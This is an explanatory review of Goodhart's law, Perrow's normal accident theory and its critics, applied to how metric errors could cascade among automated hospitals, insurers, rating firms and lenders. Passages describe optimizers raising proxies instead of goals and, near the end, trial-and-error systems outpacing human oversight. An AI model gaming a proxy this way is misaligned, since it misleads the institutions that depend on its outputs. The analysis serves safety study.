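# Interactive Complexity, Tight Coupling and Cascading Metric Failures in Automated Institutions

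## Metrics, slack and the question of spreading failure

A cascading metric failure starts when an institution acts wrongly because a number it relies on no longer reflects what it is supposed to measure. The failure cascades when other institutions use that institution's outputs as inputs and go wrong as a result. The subject combines two older lines of research. Economists and social scientists have studied how measures become less reliable once people have a reason to raise them, while sociologists and engineers have studied how small faults in power stations, aircraft and chemical plants combine into large accidents. These lines of research meet because institutions increasingly let AI systems optimize their measures and act on one another's outputs with less and less human review. Nobody can yet say in general when an error in one measure will spread to others.

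### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Institutions can rarely measure their goals directly. A school wants its pupils to learn, but learning is hard to observe, so the school and its funders look at test scores. The test score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is harder to measure. The gap between the proxy and the goal is the proxy error. There is always some error, and it does little harm while nobody relies on the scores. Once money and careers depend on them, teachers start drilling pupils on past papers. Scores rise, but the pupils may know no more than before, or may know less of whatever the test leaves out.

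This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and a 1975 article of his on monetary policy. It is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) collects cases from schools, armies, hospitals, machine learning and animal courtship, and argues that one mechanism explains them. A regulator with a goal rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for that goal. The agents can raise the proxy in several ways, only some of which serve the goal, so the reward creates pressure for the proxy to diverge from the goal. This can happen without anyone cheating, since a program that keeps whatever scores well will end up with the same shortcuts as a cynical employee. The failure is often partial, because inspections or other constraints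 can counter the pressure.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how the correlation between a goal $G$ and its measure $M$ changes as $M is optimized. The two differ by a discrepancy $\xi$, so that $G = M + \xi$. They model stronger optimization by considering only the cases where $M$ exceeds a threshold $m$, and then raising $m$. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, the correlation disappears among those cases, and pushing the measure further is useless. In the strong form, pushing it further is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses the same set-up and defines the strong form as the case where the expected goal, $E[G \mid M > m]$, falls to its lowest possible value as $m$ rises.

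In 1902, Hanoi's colonial government paid a bounty for rat tails, and some residents began breeding rats. According to John and colleagues, these residents released their rats when the programme ended, and the rat population surged.

Optimization can also succeed, with the measure staying positively correlated with the goal above some threshold and the expected goal rising to its maximum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. Roughly, an extremely high score comes from either excellent performance or a huge error, and if huge errors are common enough, they dominate the top of the ranking. So not every optimized measure fails, and anyone who predicts that a particular one will fail needs to give some account of its errors.

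A metric failure occurs when an institution acts wrongly because its proxy no longer tracks its goal. An example is a school that drops music to make room for test drills.

### Complexity and coupling

Goodhart's law covers a single measure and whoever is pursuing it. To explain how the effects spread to other parts of a system, most writers draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents, which he developed after the near-disaster at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and published as *Normal Accidents* in 1984. The theory rests on two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling.

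Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system affect each other in unplanned, unfamiliar or hidden ways. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) gives the example of a chemical plant, which uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later one, so a fault can surface far from its origin. On an assembly line, by contrast, a failure halfway along does not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end. The article's warning signs include feedback loops, controls that interact, and information that reaches operators only indirectly. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary from a US health agency, calls a system complex in this sense when no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will do.

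Tight coupling means little slack between parts, so a change in one quickly and directly changes another. *When accidents are normal* reproduces a passage from Perrow's book that describes it as "no slack or buffer or give between two items". In a tightly coupled process, the work cannot be delayed, the steps must follow a fixed order, and there is only one way to reach the goal.

Complexity and coupling form the two axes of a chart with four quadrants. Nuclear plants are complex and tightly coupled. Universities are also complex but loosely coupled, so a colleague can take an absent lecturer's class, and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. Rail transport is tightly coupled, but its interactions are mostly linear, Perrow's word for the opposite of complex. A stopped train immediately holds up the trains behind it, and everyone can see why. Most manufacturing is linear and loosely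 coupled. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) uses these four examples as reference points in trying to place AI systems on the chart.

Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are the dangerous ones. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) explains that complexity makes failures interact and coupling makes them cascade. The result is a system accident, or normal accident, in which several failures, each perhaps trivial, interact in a way nobody anticipated. Perrow uses the term narrowly, since the great majority of accidents are component failures that someone could have prevented. Perrow also excludes the financial crisis of 2008. Tight coupling did let the failures cascade, but warnings had been arriving for years and firms that were making money ignored them. A cascade can therefore happen without a system accident.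 The distinction matters in practice because acting on warnings helps only when they come before the failure.

Engineers have disputed parts of this. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, hold that tight coupling itself leads to interactive complexity, which is hard to reconcile with a chart that classes rail transport as tightly coupled but linear. They also point out that accidents can occur when no component has failed, because parts that work as designed can interact unsafely. This may well be the usual case for metrics, where a model can maximize its score as designed and still send a misleading number to the next institution.

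### Slack, buffers and redundancy

Slack is time, capacity, money or staff beyond what normal operation needs. A buffer is slack in a particular place, where it absorbs a disturbance before it reaches the next step. Construction management researchers distinguish the two because crews on building sites often have to wait for other crews. *Buffer types and methods of deployment in construction* (Bataglin, Viana and colleagues, 2021) describes a buffer as something that isolates operations from immediate interaction. For example, a stock of finished air ducts between the workshop and the site lets the fitters keep working when the workshop loses a day. Slack also includes the spare resources that let an organization adapt or change course, and *Slack in Construction* (Formoso, Tommelein and colleagues, 2021) treats it as partly overlapping with redundancy.

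Redundancy is a second way of doing or checking something, for use when the first fails. A buffer need not be redundant. Bataglin and colleagues give the example of a crew that managers deliberately schedule below full capacity, which has room to catch up even though there is no second crew. A backup pressure gauge, by contrast, is redundant but gives no one extra time.

Redundancy can also fail to protect a system. Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow notes that unexpected interactions can affect parts that were supposed to back each other up. Extra safety equipment can even start an accident. Dulac and colleagues report that at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

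The source of slack matters as much as the amount. According to *Accidents, Normal*, loosely coupled systems tend to have buffers and substitutes available by luck, while tightly coupled systems have only those that designers put in on purpose. A billing clerk who happens to look twice at an odd invoice is a buffer nobody designed. An organization that replaces the clerk with software can lose that buffer without noticing, because it never appeared in a budget. Buffers also cost money. Badly sized ones lengthen delivery times and add handling, and in a quiet year a useful buffer looks much like waste. An optimizer could plausibly cut useful buffers along with the waste, but whether optimizers do so in practice is an empirical question.

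### Contagion and common exposure

An invented example with four institutions helps distinguish these ideas. A hospital uses a billing model, an insurer uses a claims model, a rating firm grades the hospital's finances, and a lender extends credit to the hospital. Each institution uses the outputs of two of the others.

| Institution | Takes in | Puts out | Proxy | Goal behind the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
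| Hospital | Insurer's payments, lender's credit terms | Bills | Billed revenue | Fair payment for care given |
| Insurer | Hospital's bills, rating firm's grade | Payments | Share of claims that fit the usual pattern | Paying only for care that took place |
| Rating firm | Insurer's payments, lender's credit terms | A grade for the hospital | Steadiness of income | Hospital's ability to repay |
| Lender | Rating firm's grade, hospital's bills | Credit terms | Predicted loss | Getting the money back |

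Suppose the billing model, which the hospital has tuned to raise revenue, drifts toward a costlier diagnosis code for borderline patients. The care has not changed, so billed revenue now overstates it. The claims model compares each bill with other recent bills, which all look like this one, and the insurer pays. The rating firm's software treats the larger and steadier income as strength and raises the hospital's grade. The lender then extends more credit on the basis of the better grade and the bigger billings, which both come from the same inflated bills even though they seem to be separate signs of health. Meanwhile, the better grade has moved the hospital into the insurer's light-review group, so next month's bills get less scrutiny than this month's.

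That is contagion, in which a failure spreads from one institution to another through a link between them. In common exposure, many institutions depend on the same model, supplier or data, so one fault reaches all of them at once. Suppose all four rent the same document-reading software and an update makes it misread dates. All four go wrong on the same morning, though none has passed anything to the others. Cutting the links between them would not have helped, but using four different suppliers would have, although it would have done nothing about the inflated bills. Real failures may well combine the two, with a shared fault starting several errors that then spread through the links.

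The year-2000 computer problem was a case of common exposure with very little contagion. Many machines stored the year as two digits, and some failed when the date rolled over. *Accidents, Normal* mentions failures in cash machines, credit card systems, power plants and traffic lights, and notes that they stayed isolated. Perrow took this as a sign that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had believed. But organizations had spent years repairing software, and staff were watching for faults that night, so the episode is reassuring mainly about systems that have had such preparation.

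### A race between spread and correction

When an error enters the ring of four, outputs pass it on while checks, delays and reserves catch or absorb it. Whether the error stays local depends on which process is faster. Dulac and colleagues describe system accidents similarly, as events that would be easy to contain in a loosely coupled system but escalate before operators can understand them and act.

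Suppose the four institutions in the invented case exchange outputs every night, and an auditor compares the bills with patients' records once a quarter. About ninety exchanges take place between audits. With monthly exchanges and an equally competent auditor, there would be three. The damage depends on how much of an error each link transmits as well as on speed. If the insurer caps its payments, for example, an inflated bill reaches the rating firm as a smaller distortion. An error that shrinks with each exchange can do less damage over ninety exchanges than a growing error does over three.

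Automation can plausibly speed up both the spread of errors and their correction. Bianchi and colleagues observe that, at an equal error rate, a faster system makes more errors in less time. They add that older translation software ran in separate steps, each with a check that could stop an error from moving on, whereas a single end-to-end model has no such checks. But software can also check things quickly, and institutions can choose to leave time for correction. Air traffic control does this by keeping aircraft well apart, which gives controllers a chance to fix a mistake before it matters. If errors spread faster than they are corrected across enough institutions, the danger becomes a systemic risk, meaning the risk that the whole system fails rather than any one member.

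The evidence on how failures spread ranges from studies of real disasters to conceptual arguments. The disasters mostly involved plants, vehicles and weapons, so applying the findings to billing software requires further argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this caution explicit, stating that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the interactions in it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) applies the theory more readily. It describes a highly optimized supply chain in which a minor disruption leads to sudden collapse, but offers this as a possibility, without data. Such conceptual arguments can identify a mechanism without establishing how often it operates.

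Researchers can use mathematical models to derive the exact conditions under which an error grows or fades, provided the models' assumptions resemble the institutions in question. In experiments with networks of AI agents, they can plant an error and follow it, so the cause is clear, though the setting is artificial. Field data on buffers come from organizations under actual strain, but organizations with more slack tend to differ in other ways too, which makes the effect of slack hard to isolate. Records of deployed systems bear most directly on the question but are the least complete, because an error that a clerk catches seldom leaves any trace.

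## Accident theory and how it has been tested

Perrow developed the theory of normal accidents from the failure of one reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. He first prepared a paper on the organizational side of the accident for the President's Commission. *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) then challenged the prevailing belief that better training, equipment or design could prevent accidents and that safety systems would contain any that still occurred. The industry acted on that belief with a new training program and design changes, which Perrow thought useful but minor.

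### Three Mile Island

Two loops of water carried heat out of the reactor. The primary loop ran through the core under high pressure and passed its heat to a secondary loop, where the water boiled and drove a turbine. *Book Review* traces the start of the accident to the equipment that cleaned the secondary water. Perhaps a cup of water leaked past its seals, probably causing a false signal, and two pumps stopped. The turbine shut down, and the secondary loop no longer took heat from the reactor.

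Emergency pumps started as designed, but they had no effect because maintenance workers had closed the valves in their path two days earlier. An operator confirmed that the pumps were running. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that could have revealed the closed valves, and the crew took eight minutes to discover the problem.

The reactor shut down automatically, but a reactor goes on producing heat for days after the chain reaction stops. As pressure in the primary loop rose, a relief valve opened to let water out. It should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated to the operators that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The signal was a proxy for the valve's position, and probably a good one on most days. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and released 32,000 gallons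 of cooling water.

At the lower pressure, steam bubbles formed in the core, and steam cools fuel rods much less well than water does. Pumps began injecting cold water, but the operators cut the flow back because their instruments suggested that the pressurizer, a tank that cushions the pipes with a pocket of steam, was about to fill with water. The designers had never considered that steam in the wrong place could produce this reading. The operators were trained to keep the tank from filling, because a full tank leaves the pipes exposed to shock waves. More than half of the core melted. According to *Accidents, Normal*, all of it could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

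The stopped pumps, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light had all taken effect within thirteen seconds. Three of the four failures had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of them alone.

### Perrow's argument

Perrow generalizes from this to argue that any part of a system can fail, including the procedures and the people. Designers add backups, buffers and alarms to protect against the failures they anticipate. But in a system with many hidden connections, two or more small failures will occasionally combine in a way that nobody anticipated. The combination can get past the safeguards and give the operators readings that make no sense to them. If the system is also tightly coupled, the damage spreads while they are still trying to work out what is wrong.

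*Book Review* adds that an operator facing ambiguous readings forms a tentative picture of the problem and acts on it. If the first few results fit, the operator forgets that the picture was tentative and finds later contradictory readings mysterious instead of treating them as clues. Perrow summarized Three Mile Island by saying, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

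Perrow concluded that society should abandon some systems with great potential for catastrophe, scale them back, or redesign them to be more linear and more loosely coupled.

A system accident need not be a catastrophe, and Perrow later came to think catastrophes are surprisingly hard to produce. The gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Perrow classes it as an avoidable accident caused by large mistakes by designers, managers and workers. But the catastrophe also required a large volume of poison, the right wind, and a population living nearby without warning. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same potential as Bhopal but lacked the other conditions. Judging a system's safety by its disasters therefore misses most of its serious failures.

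### When safeguards add to the problem

Adding a second part is the obvious remedy for an unreliable one, but it helps less when both can fail for the same reason. Suppose that two inspectors each miss one faulty item in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss one faulty item in ten thousand. But if one faulty item in a thousand has a fault that neither can see, perhaps because both learned the job from the same manual, they both miss at least one in a thousand, which is ten times as many. Hiring a third inspector trained from that manual would barely help.

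The space shuttle Challenger is the standard real example of redundancy failing. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, recount that the rocket joints had two rubber seals, and that the failure of the first caused the second to fail. Managers launched in cold weather partly because they believed the second seal would hold if the first did not. Redundancy can thus fail physically and also encourage the risk it was supposed to cover. It also makes a system harder to understand, because every extra part adds connections.

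Leveson and colleagues accept this much of Perrow's case, but object that he treats redundancy as the only way to make a system safer, when engineers regard it as one of the least effective and most expensive. Engineers can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, separate parts that don't need to touch, or shape two plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong wires. Such changes often make the design simpler. Redundancy protects a loosely coupled system against random breakdowns of single components, but not against an error in the design. For an institution worried about a bad metric, adding a second reviewer who looks at the same score guards against carelessness but not against the score being wrong.

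### The dilemma of control

Perrow also argued that complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of organization. When small failures interact in unexpected ways, only the people close to the equipment can make sense of them, so they need authority to act on their own judgment. When the process is fast and its steps follow a fixed order, somebody with a view of the whole system must coordinate the response, because an improvised fix in one place can cause damage elsewhere. An organization can hardly do both at once. Perrow found that risky systems were usually too centralized, though central responses to failures had advantages. He saw no clear solution except massive redesign, with some loss of efficiency.

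Leveson and colleagues use two cases to narrow the dilemma. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking seaman may call off a landing. The seaman doesn't need a view of the whole system, because the sky around a carrier is usually almost empty and a plane that does not land is nearly always safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of a plane taking off from a crossing runway, and there have been near misses of this kind. Local authority works well where stopping is safe for everybody else. In the invented case of the hospital and its insurer, a clerk who holds back a suspicious payment is like the seaman as long as the hospital has cash in reserve, but more like the pilot if the hospital would miss a loan payment as a result.

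### The Berkeley field studies

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organizations that did dangerous work with few accidents: two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, the management of an electricity grid, and fire-fighting teams. Their fieldwork led to high reliability theory, which holds that the right habits and structures can prevent accidents in hazardous systems. The researchers reported deep technical expertise, stable processes, a high priority on safety, close attention to small problems, and effective redundancy. On a carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, which stops a landing plane, and an officer called the air boss oversees them.

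The theory's answer to Perrow's dilemma is that, in a crisis, decisions move to experienced people on the front line, who may set aside a rule that does not fit the situation.

The researchers studied only organizations with good records, so their work cannot show whether organizations with bad records had the same habits. Roberts defined a high reliability organization as one that could have failed catastrophically on the order of tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any hazardous activity meets this test, since one can imagine a failure at every second of the day. They would compare accident rates for the same activity over the same operating time, and they note that carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate by that standard.

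These organizations may also never have been the kind that worried Perrow. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors that barely interact and limit what passes between them. The researchers visited aircraft carriers in peacetime, when crews can delay or divert aircraft without much consequence. La Porte and a co-author, Paula Consolini, themselves described people who knew "almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity. Dulac and colleagues conclude that the good safety records of these loosely coupled systems support Perrow.

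A defender of the Berkeley group could fairly answer that somebody had to create and maintain that slack, because commercial pressure would have packed the aircraft closer together. The harder question is whether organizations with other goals can copy the result. Leveson and colleagues found only one organization that clearly put safety first in everything, the US Navy's SUBSAFE program, which protects submarines against flooding. The program had lost no submarine to hull failure in 45 years. But SUBSAFE has a single narrow aim, and the Navy faces no competitors. NASA was under schedule pressure before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, and employees had screensavers that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline for the space station.

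### Sagan's comparison

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in a 1993 book on the safety of US nuclear weapons. He collected accidents and near misses from the nuclear defence system and examined each from both points of view. By Perrow's account in *Accidents, Normal*, high reliability theory fared worse. Training was often ineffective, and organizations frequently failed to learn from accidents or drew the wrong lessons, because the many groups involved were protecting their own interests. Sagan added these group interests to Perrow's theory, along with the limits of people's reasoning under uncertainty. Both make normal safety efforts less effective, and neither appears on a chart of complexity and coupling.

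Perrow was not really a neutral judge of this debate, and the same near misses can be read another way. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes a false alert in 1979, when data from a training tape entered the missile warning computers just as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed. The United States began preparing to retaliate against a Soviet attack that did not exist. Followers of Perrow see two trivial faults combining, while followers of La Porte can point out that nobody launched an attack. Leveson and colleagues observe that Sagan's whole collection can show either how lucky the country was or how well its defences held, and that no accidental nuclear detonation has occurred in more than 60 years. Choosing between these readings would require knowing how many such coincidences to expect, which cannot be worked out from a set of near misses.

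### What "inevitable" predicts

The missing number is a general weakness in the theory. If a system has a constant chance $p$ of an accident each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one accident in $n$ years is

$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

which approaches certainty for any $p$ above zero. With $p$ at one in ten, an accident becomes more likely than not within seven years. With $p$ at one in ten thousand, that takes nearly 7,000 years. Accidents are "inevitable" in both systems, and no finite run of quiet years can refute the claim. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* adds a smaller complaint about the word, that complexity and coupling do not produce an accident by themselves. A plant has both properties on all the days when nothing goes wrong.

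A short record without accidents is also weak evidence of safety. *Book Review* reports that worldwide experience totaled about 500 reactor-years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident, but fewer than 35 with reactors of that size. Even 35 reactor-years without an accident would have been consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a risk of about 8 percent per reactor per year.

Perrow replies that "normal" refers to where an accident comes from, and that such accidents may be quite rare. This is consistent, but it means the theory can be tested only by comparison. Systems that are complex and tightly coupled should have more system accidents than similar systems that are not. Leveson and colleagues argue that the comparison fails across industries. Perrow's chart classes commercial aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet they have very few accidents, while mining is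 in a safer part of the chart and has always killed many people. Perrow's theory partly answers this objection, because he predicts only system accidents and expects mines to have many preventable component failures. Industries also differ in their hazards. A bakery may be as complicated as a chemical plant, but its products are not toxic.

A more damaging problem is how Perrow placed the industries on the chart. He conceded that he may have relied partly on a rough idea of how often each industry had system accidents, and wrote that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity" within the original scheme. A proper test would need to measure the complexity and coupling of individual designs before looking at their accidents.

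### Refineries

Frederick Wolf attempted such a test on oil refineries in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). Refineries are suitable because many do similar work with different layouts. According to Sammarco's *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, Wolf treated a refinery as a set of processing units, the pipes that link them, and the points where pipes meet and operators monitor flow, pressure and temperature. Wolf used these to build an index of the largest number of states the plant could be in. That number grows very quickly as parts are added. Ten valves that are either open or shut allow 1,024 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million.

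Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions. This finding is the best quantitative support Perrow's theory has received, because the data include plants that had no major accident. Sammarco notes that the index applies only to refineries and that the test covers a narrow class of accidents.

The outcome measure also probably includes many of the plain component failures that Perrow distinguishes from system accidents. The Center for Public Integrity (2011) reported that companies blamed equipment failure for about half of some 7,600 accidental releases from US refineries over a decade. A refinery with more units and pipes has more things that can leak, so complex plants could have more releases without any surprising interactions. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know the cause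 of each release as well as the count.

Wolf's follow-up study, *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), bears more directly on slack. It examined 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship ($p = .01$) between the resources available to a refinery and its accidental releases. The p-value measures how surprising the pattern would be if no relationship existed, not how large the effect is. Wolf suggests that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the chemistry, so two refineries with the same pipes could have different amounts of slack because one is short of money.

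*Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety* uses a sample of the same size from the same years, and controls for complexity and coupling. It also links available resources to workers' injury rates. Surprisingly, capital spending on health, environment and safety had no significant relationship with either releases or injuries. General slack may protect a plant better than equipment bought for safety, or well-funded refineries may simply be better run. But refineries may also spend more on safety after a bad year, which would hide the benefit of that spending, and a sample of 70 plants could miss a modest effect.

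Sammarco tested an earlier step in Perrow's argument, the claim that complexity stops operators from understanding a system. Thirty-two people operated simulated versions of a lighting control system, some more complex and some less, and rated how predictable, observable and usable they were. Everyone used both kinds, and half started with each. Sammarco described the software's requirements as a network and calculated 15 measures of it, such as the number of independent paths from an input to an output. Five measures correlated with the ratings, and people found the system less predictable, observable and usable as complexity rose. So at least some aspects of complexity can be measured before anything goes wrong. This partly answers the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who complained that Perrow's concepts were ill-defined and lacked criteria for measuring them. No accidents occurred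 in the experiment, so it doesn't show how much such confusion raises the accident rate.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson and colleagues argue that both schools confuse safety, which means that a system avoids unacceptable losses, with reliability, which means that a part does what its specification requires. The type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl had a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures.

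The Mars Polar Lander was lost even though its legs, software and engines all met their specifications. As the spacecraft came down, its legs unfolded and their sensors produced a brief false signal, which the engineers considered normal. The onboard software was programmed to treat that kind of signal as a landing, so it shut down the engines, as a second copy of the software would also have done, and the craft fell to the surface.

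Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem. Engineers first state the conditions that must always hold, for example that aircraft stay a minimum distance apart. They then ask who or what enforces each condition, what information reaches that controller, and whether the controller's understanding of the process can become inaccurate. In this scheme, an accident means that control was inadequate, whether or not anything broke. The same analysis extends to organizations. Before the ferry disaster at Zeebrugge in Belgium, separate people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each decision could look correct to the person making it, and nobody could see how the decisions would combine.

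In the hospital example, payments should match treatment, but the insurer's model cannot enforce this by comparing bills with one another.

Leveson and colleagues differ from Perrow less than the tone of the dispute suggests. They agree that complexity and coupling raise risk, and they recommend reducing both. But they deny that accidents are inevitable in whole industries, because engineers choose how tightly to couple a design. Perrow can answer that looser coupling reduces efficiency. Canada's CANDU reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. Leveson's group has applied its method to real organizations, mostly through modelling. One analysis for NASA used a model of the organization, in which attempts to speed up development improved the schedule by less than 2 percent, because of the extra rework, and made the design much less safe. It remains open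 whether organizations that use the method have fewer accidents than those that do not.

### Military software

Ding studies four cases of military software and argues that both older schools begin their analysis too late. They examine how a military unit operates a system after delivery, but the important safety decisions often come years earlier, when contractors write the requirements. The US military has usually bought software in a fixed sequence of specification, design, building and testing. In this sequence, users see the software near the end, when changes are expensive.

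In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after the crew reported that the plane was descending when it was actually climbing. In the 1970s, an engineer on the ship's combat system had argued unsuccessfully for a display showing whether an aircraft was gaining or losing height. Without it, operators had to compare successive altitude figures themselves during combat. Another possible cause, according to one reconstruction, is that the computer had automatically given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received accurate data about the Navy plane instead of the airliner.

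Some accounts call this a freak coincidence, which would make it a normal accident. Ding replies that a system that reassigns numbers by itself should obviously alert its users, and that designers working with those users would have had a better chance of noticing the problem. Two other cases are similar. In the 2003 Iraq war, three of the Patriot missile system's 12 engagements involved friendly aircraft, and training exercises had already shown that the system had trouble telling friend from foe. In 2017, a confusing touch-screen system left the crew of the destroyer John S. McCain unsure which station controlled the propellers, and the ship hit a tanker, killing ten sailors. Better-trained crews might have helped in each case, as high reliability theory would predict, but they could not have redesigned the displays.

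In the fourth case, the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, planning software began to fail because there were far more flights than it could handle. Its developers, who worked in continual contact with users, fixed it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was one short mission with lower stakes than the others. All three accidents involved software bought in the older way, so Ding can trace a plausible path from procurement to accident but cannot estimate how much the alternative would reduce the risk. The findings are also compatible with the older theories, since Ding argues that poor development is one reason armed forces end up with complex and tightly coupled systems.

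### The crisis of 2008 and the question of who knew

A system accident requires that nobody anticipated the interaction, and this condition has caused more difficulty for the theory than either complexity or coupling. Scholars disagreed about whether the 2008 financial crisis met it. *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown* (2010) argues that the financial sector had become highly complex and tightly coupled, and that unusually high mortgage defaults were the component failure that set off the rest. Perrow, who founded the theory, had listed banking and finance among the systems it applies to nine years earlier. He accepted that the sector was complex and tightly coupled, but argued in the same volume, in *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010), that the cause was the behaviour of key people who knew they were exposing their firms, their clients and society to great risks.

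Perrow's restraint is admirable, but it makes the theory hard to use, because someone nearly always knew something about the hazard beforehand. Hopkins questions even the founding case in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), and his doubt has some force because three of the accident's four failures had happened before. Kroll, Smart and colleagues go further in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), arguing that the hazards in human-made catastrophes such as Three Mile Island, Bhopal and Challenger were well known beforehand, and that social, political and economic pressures kept organizations from acting.

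How much weight such knowledge deserves depends on when people had it and exactly what they knew. Knowing that a valve sometimes sticks is different from knowing that it will stick while a light indicates otherwise and two other valves are closed. Hindsight can also distort investigators' judgment. Safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it had a leak, then returned afterward and called it an accident waiting to happen. However, an interaction may be unanticipated only because nobody looked for it. *Safety and accident analysis* (2019), on the explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia, describes a standard exercise in which engineers systematically imagine everything that might go wrong in a plant. Investigators found that the exercise had covered some of Longford's risks and left out others.

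Which remedy could work for a failing metric depends on this distinction. If managers know that a score has stopped tracking its goal but keep using it because they are rewarded for it, the incentives have to change, since better monitoring would only show managers what they already know. Changing the incentives will not, however, reveal a drift that nobody can see.

### From plants to linked institutions

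Most of this evidence concerns single organizations that operate physical equipment such as pipes, runways or missiles. Perrow thought the theory suited systems whose parts have fixed connections, such as one plant or one aircraft, and expected such systems to be loosely coupled to one another. Perrow saw the links between organizations as more like a web, in which people find substitutes and workarounds that no engineer planned. For example, a hospital with an unpaid bill can telephone the insurer. How much protection these workarounds give is an open question, and *Accidents, Normal* identifies it as a gap in the research.

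Accident researchers have occasionally followed a failure beyond the system where it began. The sociologist Lee Clarke studied the dioxin contamination of a government building in Binghamton, New York. A simple component failure caused the accident, but the organizations that responded fought over its cause, the risk and who should run the cleanup, and their failures cascaded. Perrow describes a large reinsurance company that discovered it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring property well. It hired more traders and cut the number of property inspectors. The remaining inspectors had too little time to rate risks properly, and the company encouraged them to accept dangerous properties to bring in more premiums. Fires and explosions increased, but currency gains more than covered the claims. The company's pursuit of one number removed a buffer in another industry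 while making its own accounts look better. This is the closest case in this literature to a cascading metric failure, but it is an anecdote about an unnamed firm.

Case studies like these can show that a path to an accident exists, but not how often institutions follow it, because researchers begin from the accident. Perrow makes this criticism of accident investigations in general. Investigators blame conditions A and B in the plant that failed without visiting the plants that had A and B and no accident, so they may miss a third condition that made the difference.

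Wolf's sample of 70 refineries included uneventful plants, so it can support a comparison that the single case of Three Mile Island cannot. To repeat the design for hospitals, insurers and lenders, researchers would have to measure how many outputs each institution takes from others, how quickly it acts on them, and how much money and staff time it has to spare. They would also have to count failures, which may be harder than it is for refineries. A chemical release is a recognizable event, and refinery companies report accidental releases to a national centre run by the US Coast Guard. An insurer that pays a thousand inflated bills because they resemble one another may record all of them as correct decisions.

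## Why automation might bring these conditions to institutions, and why it might not

Nobody has yet measured coupling across a set of hospitals, insurers and lenders as Wolf measured it across refineries. The case for expecting automation to tighten that coupling is mostly reasoning, and several people supplied the steps. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, suggested that many uses of AI may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Chan applied Perrow's theory to AI in 2021, and Bianchi and colleagues built on both. Other steps come from forecasts about the economy as a whole. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

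1. Institutions optimize proxies, and automation lets them do so harder.
2. Institutions use one another's outputs as inputs.
3. Automation removes delay, substitutes and human discretion from those links, which tightens the coupling.
4. Shared models and feedback loops add hidden interactions, which raises complexity.
5. So errors outrun correction.

### Optimizing proxies

The claim that institutions optimize proxies is the least disputed of these. John and colleagues explain why they can hardly do otherwise. An institution's goals are hard to observe, and it can't foresee everything its rewards will lead to. It also has to rank its options, and a consistent ranking amounts to a single score.

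Automation through machine learning allows far more trial and error, which favours goals that are easy to measure. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) imagines a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Nobody can use trial and error in this way to help Bob work out whether a vote for Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick measurement separates good help from bad. Christiano expects people to cope for a while by noticing bad proxies, improving them and banning abuses. He expects this work eventually to become too complicated for unaided people and to need its own trial and error, again aimed at something easy to measure.

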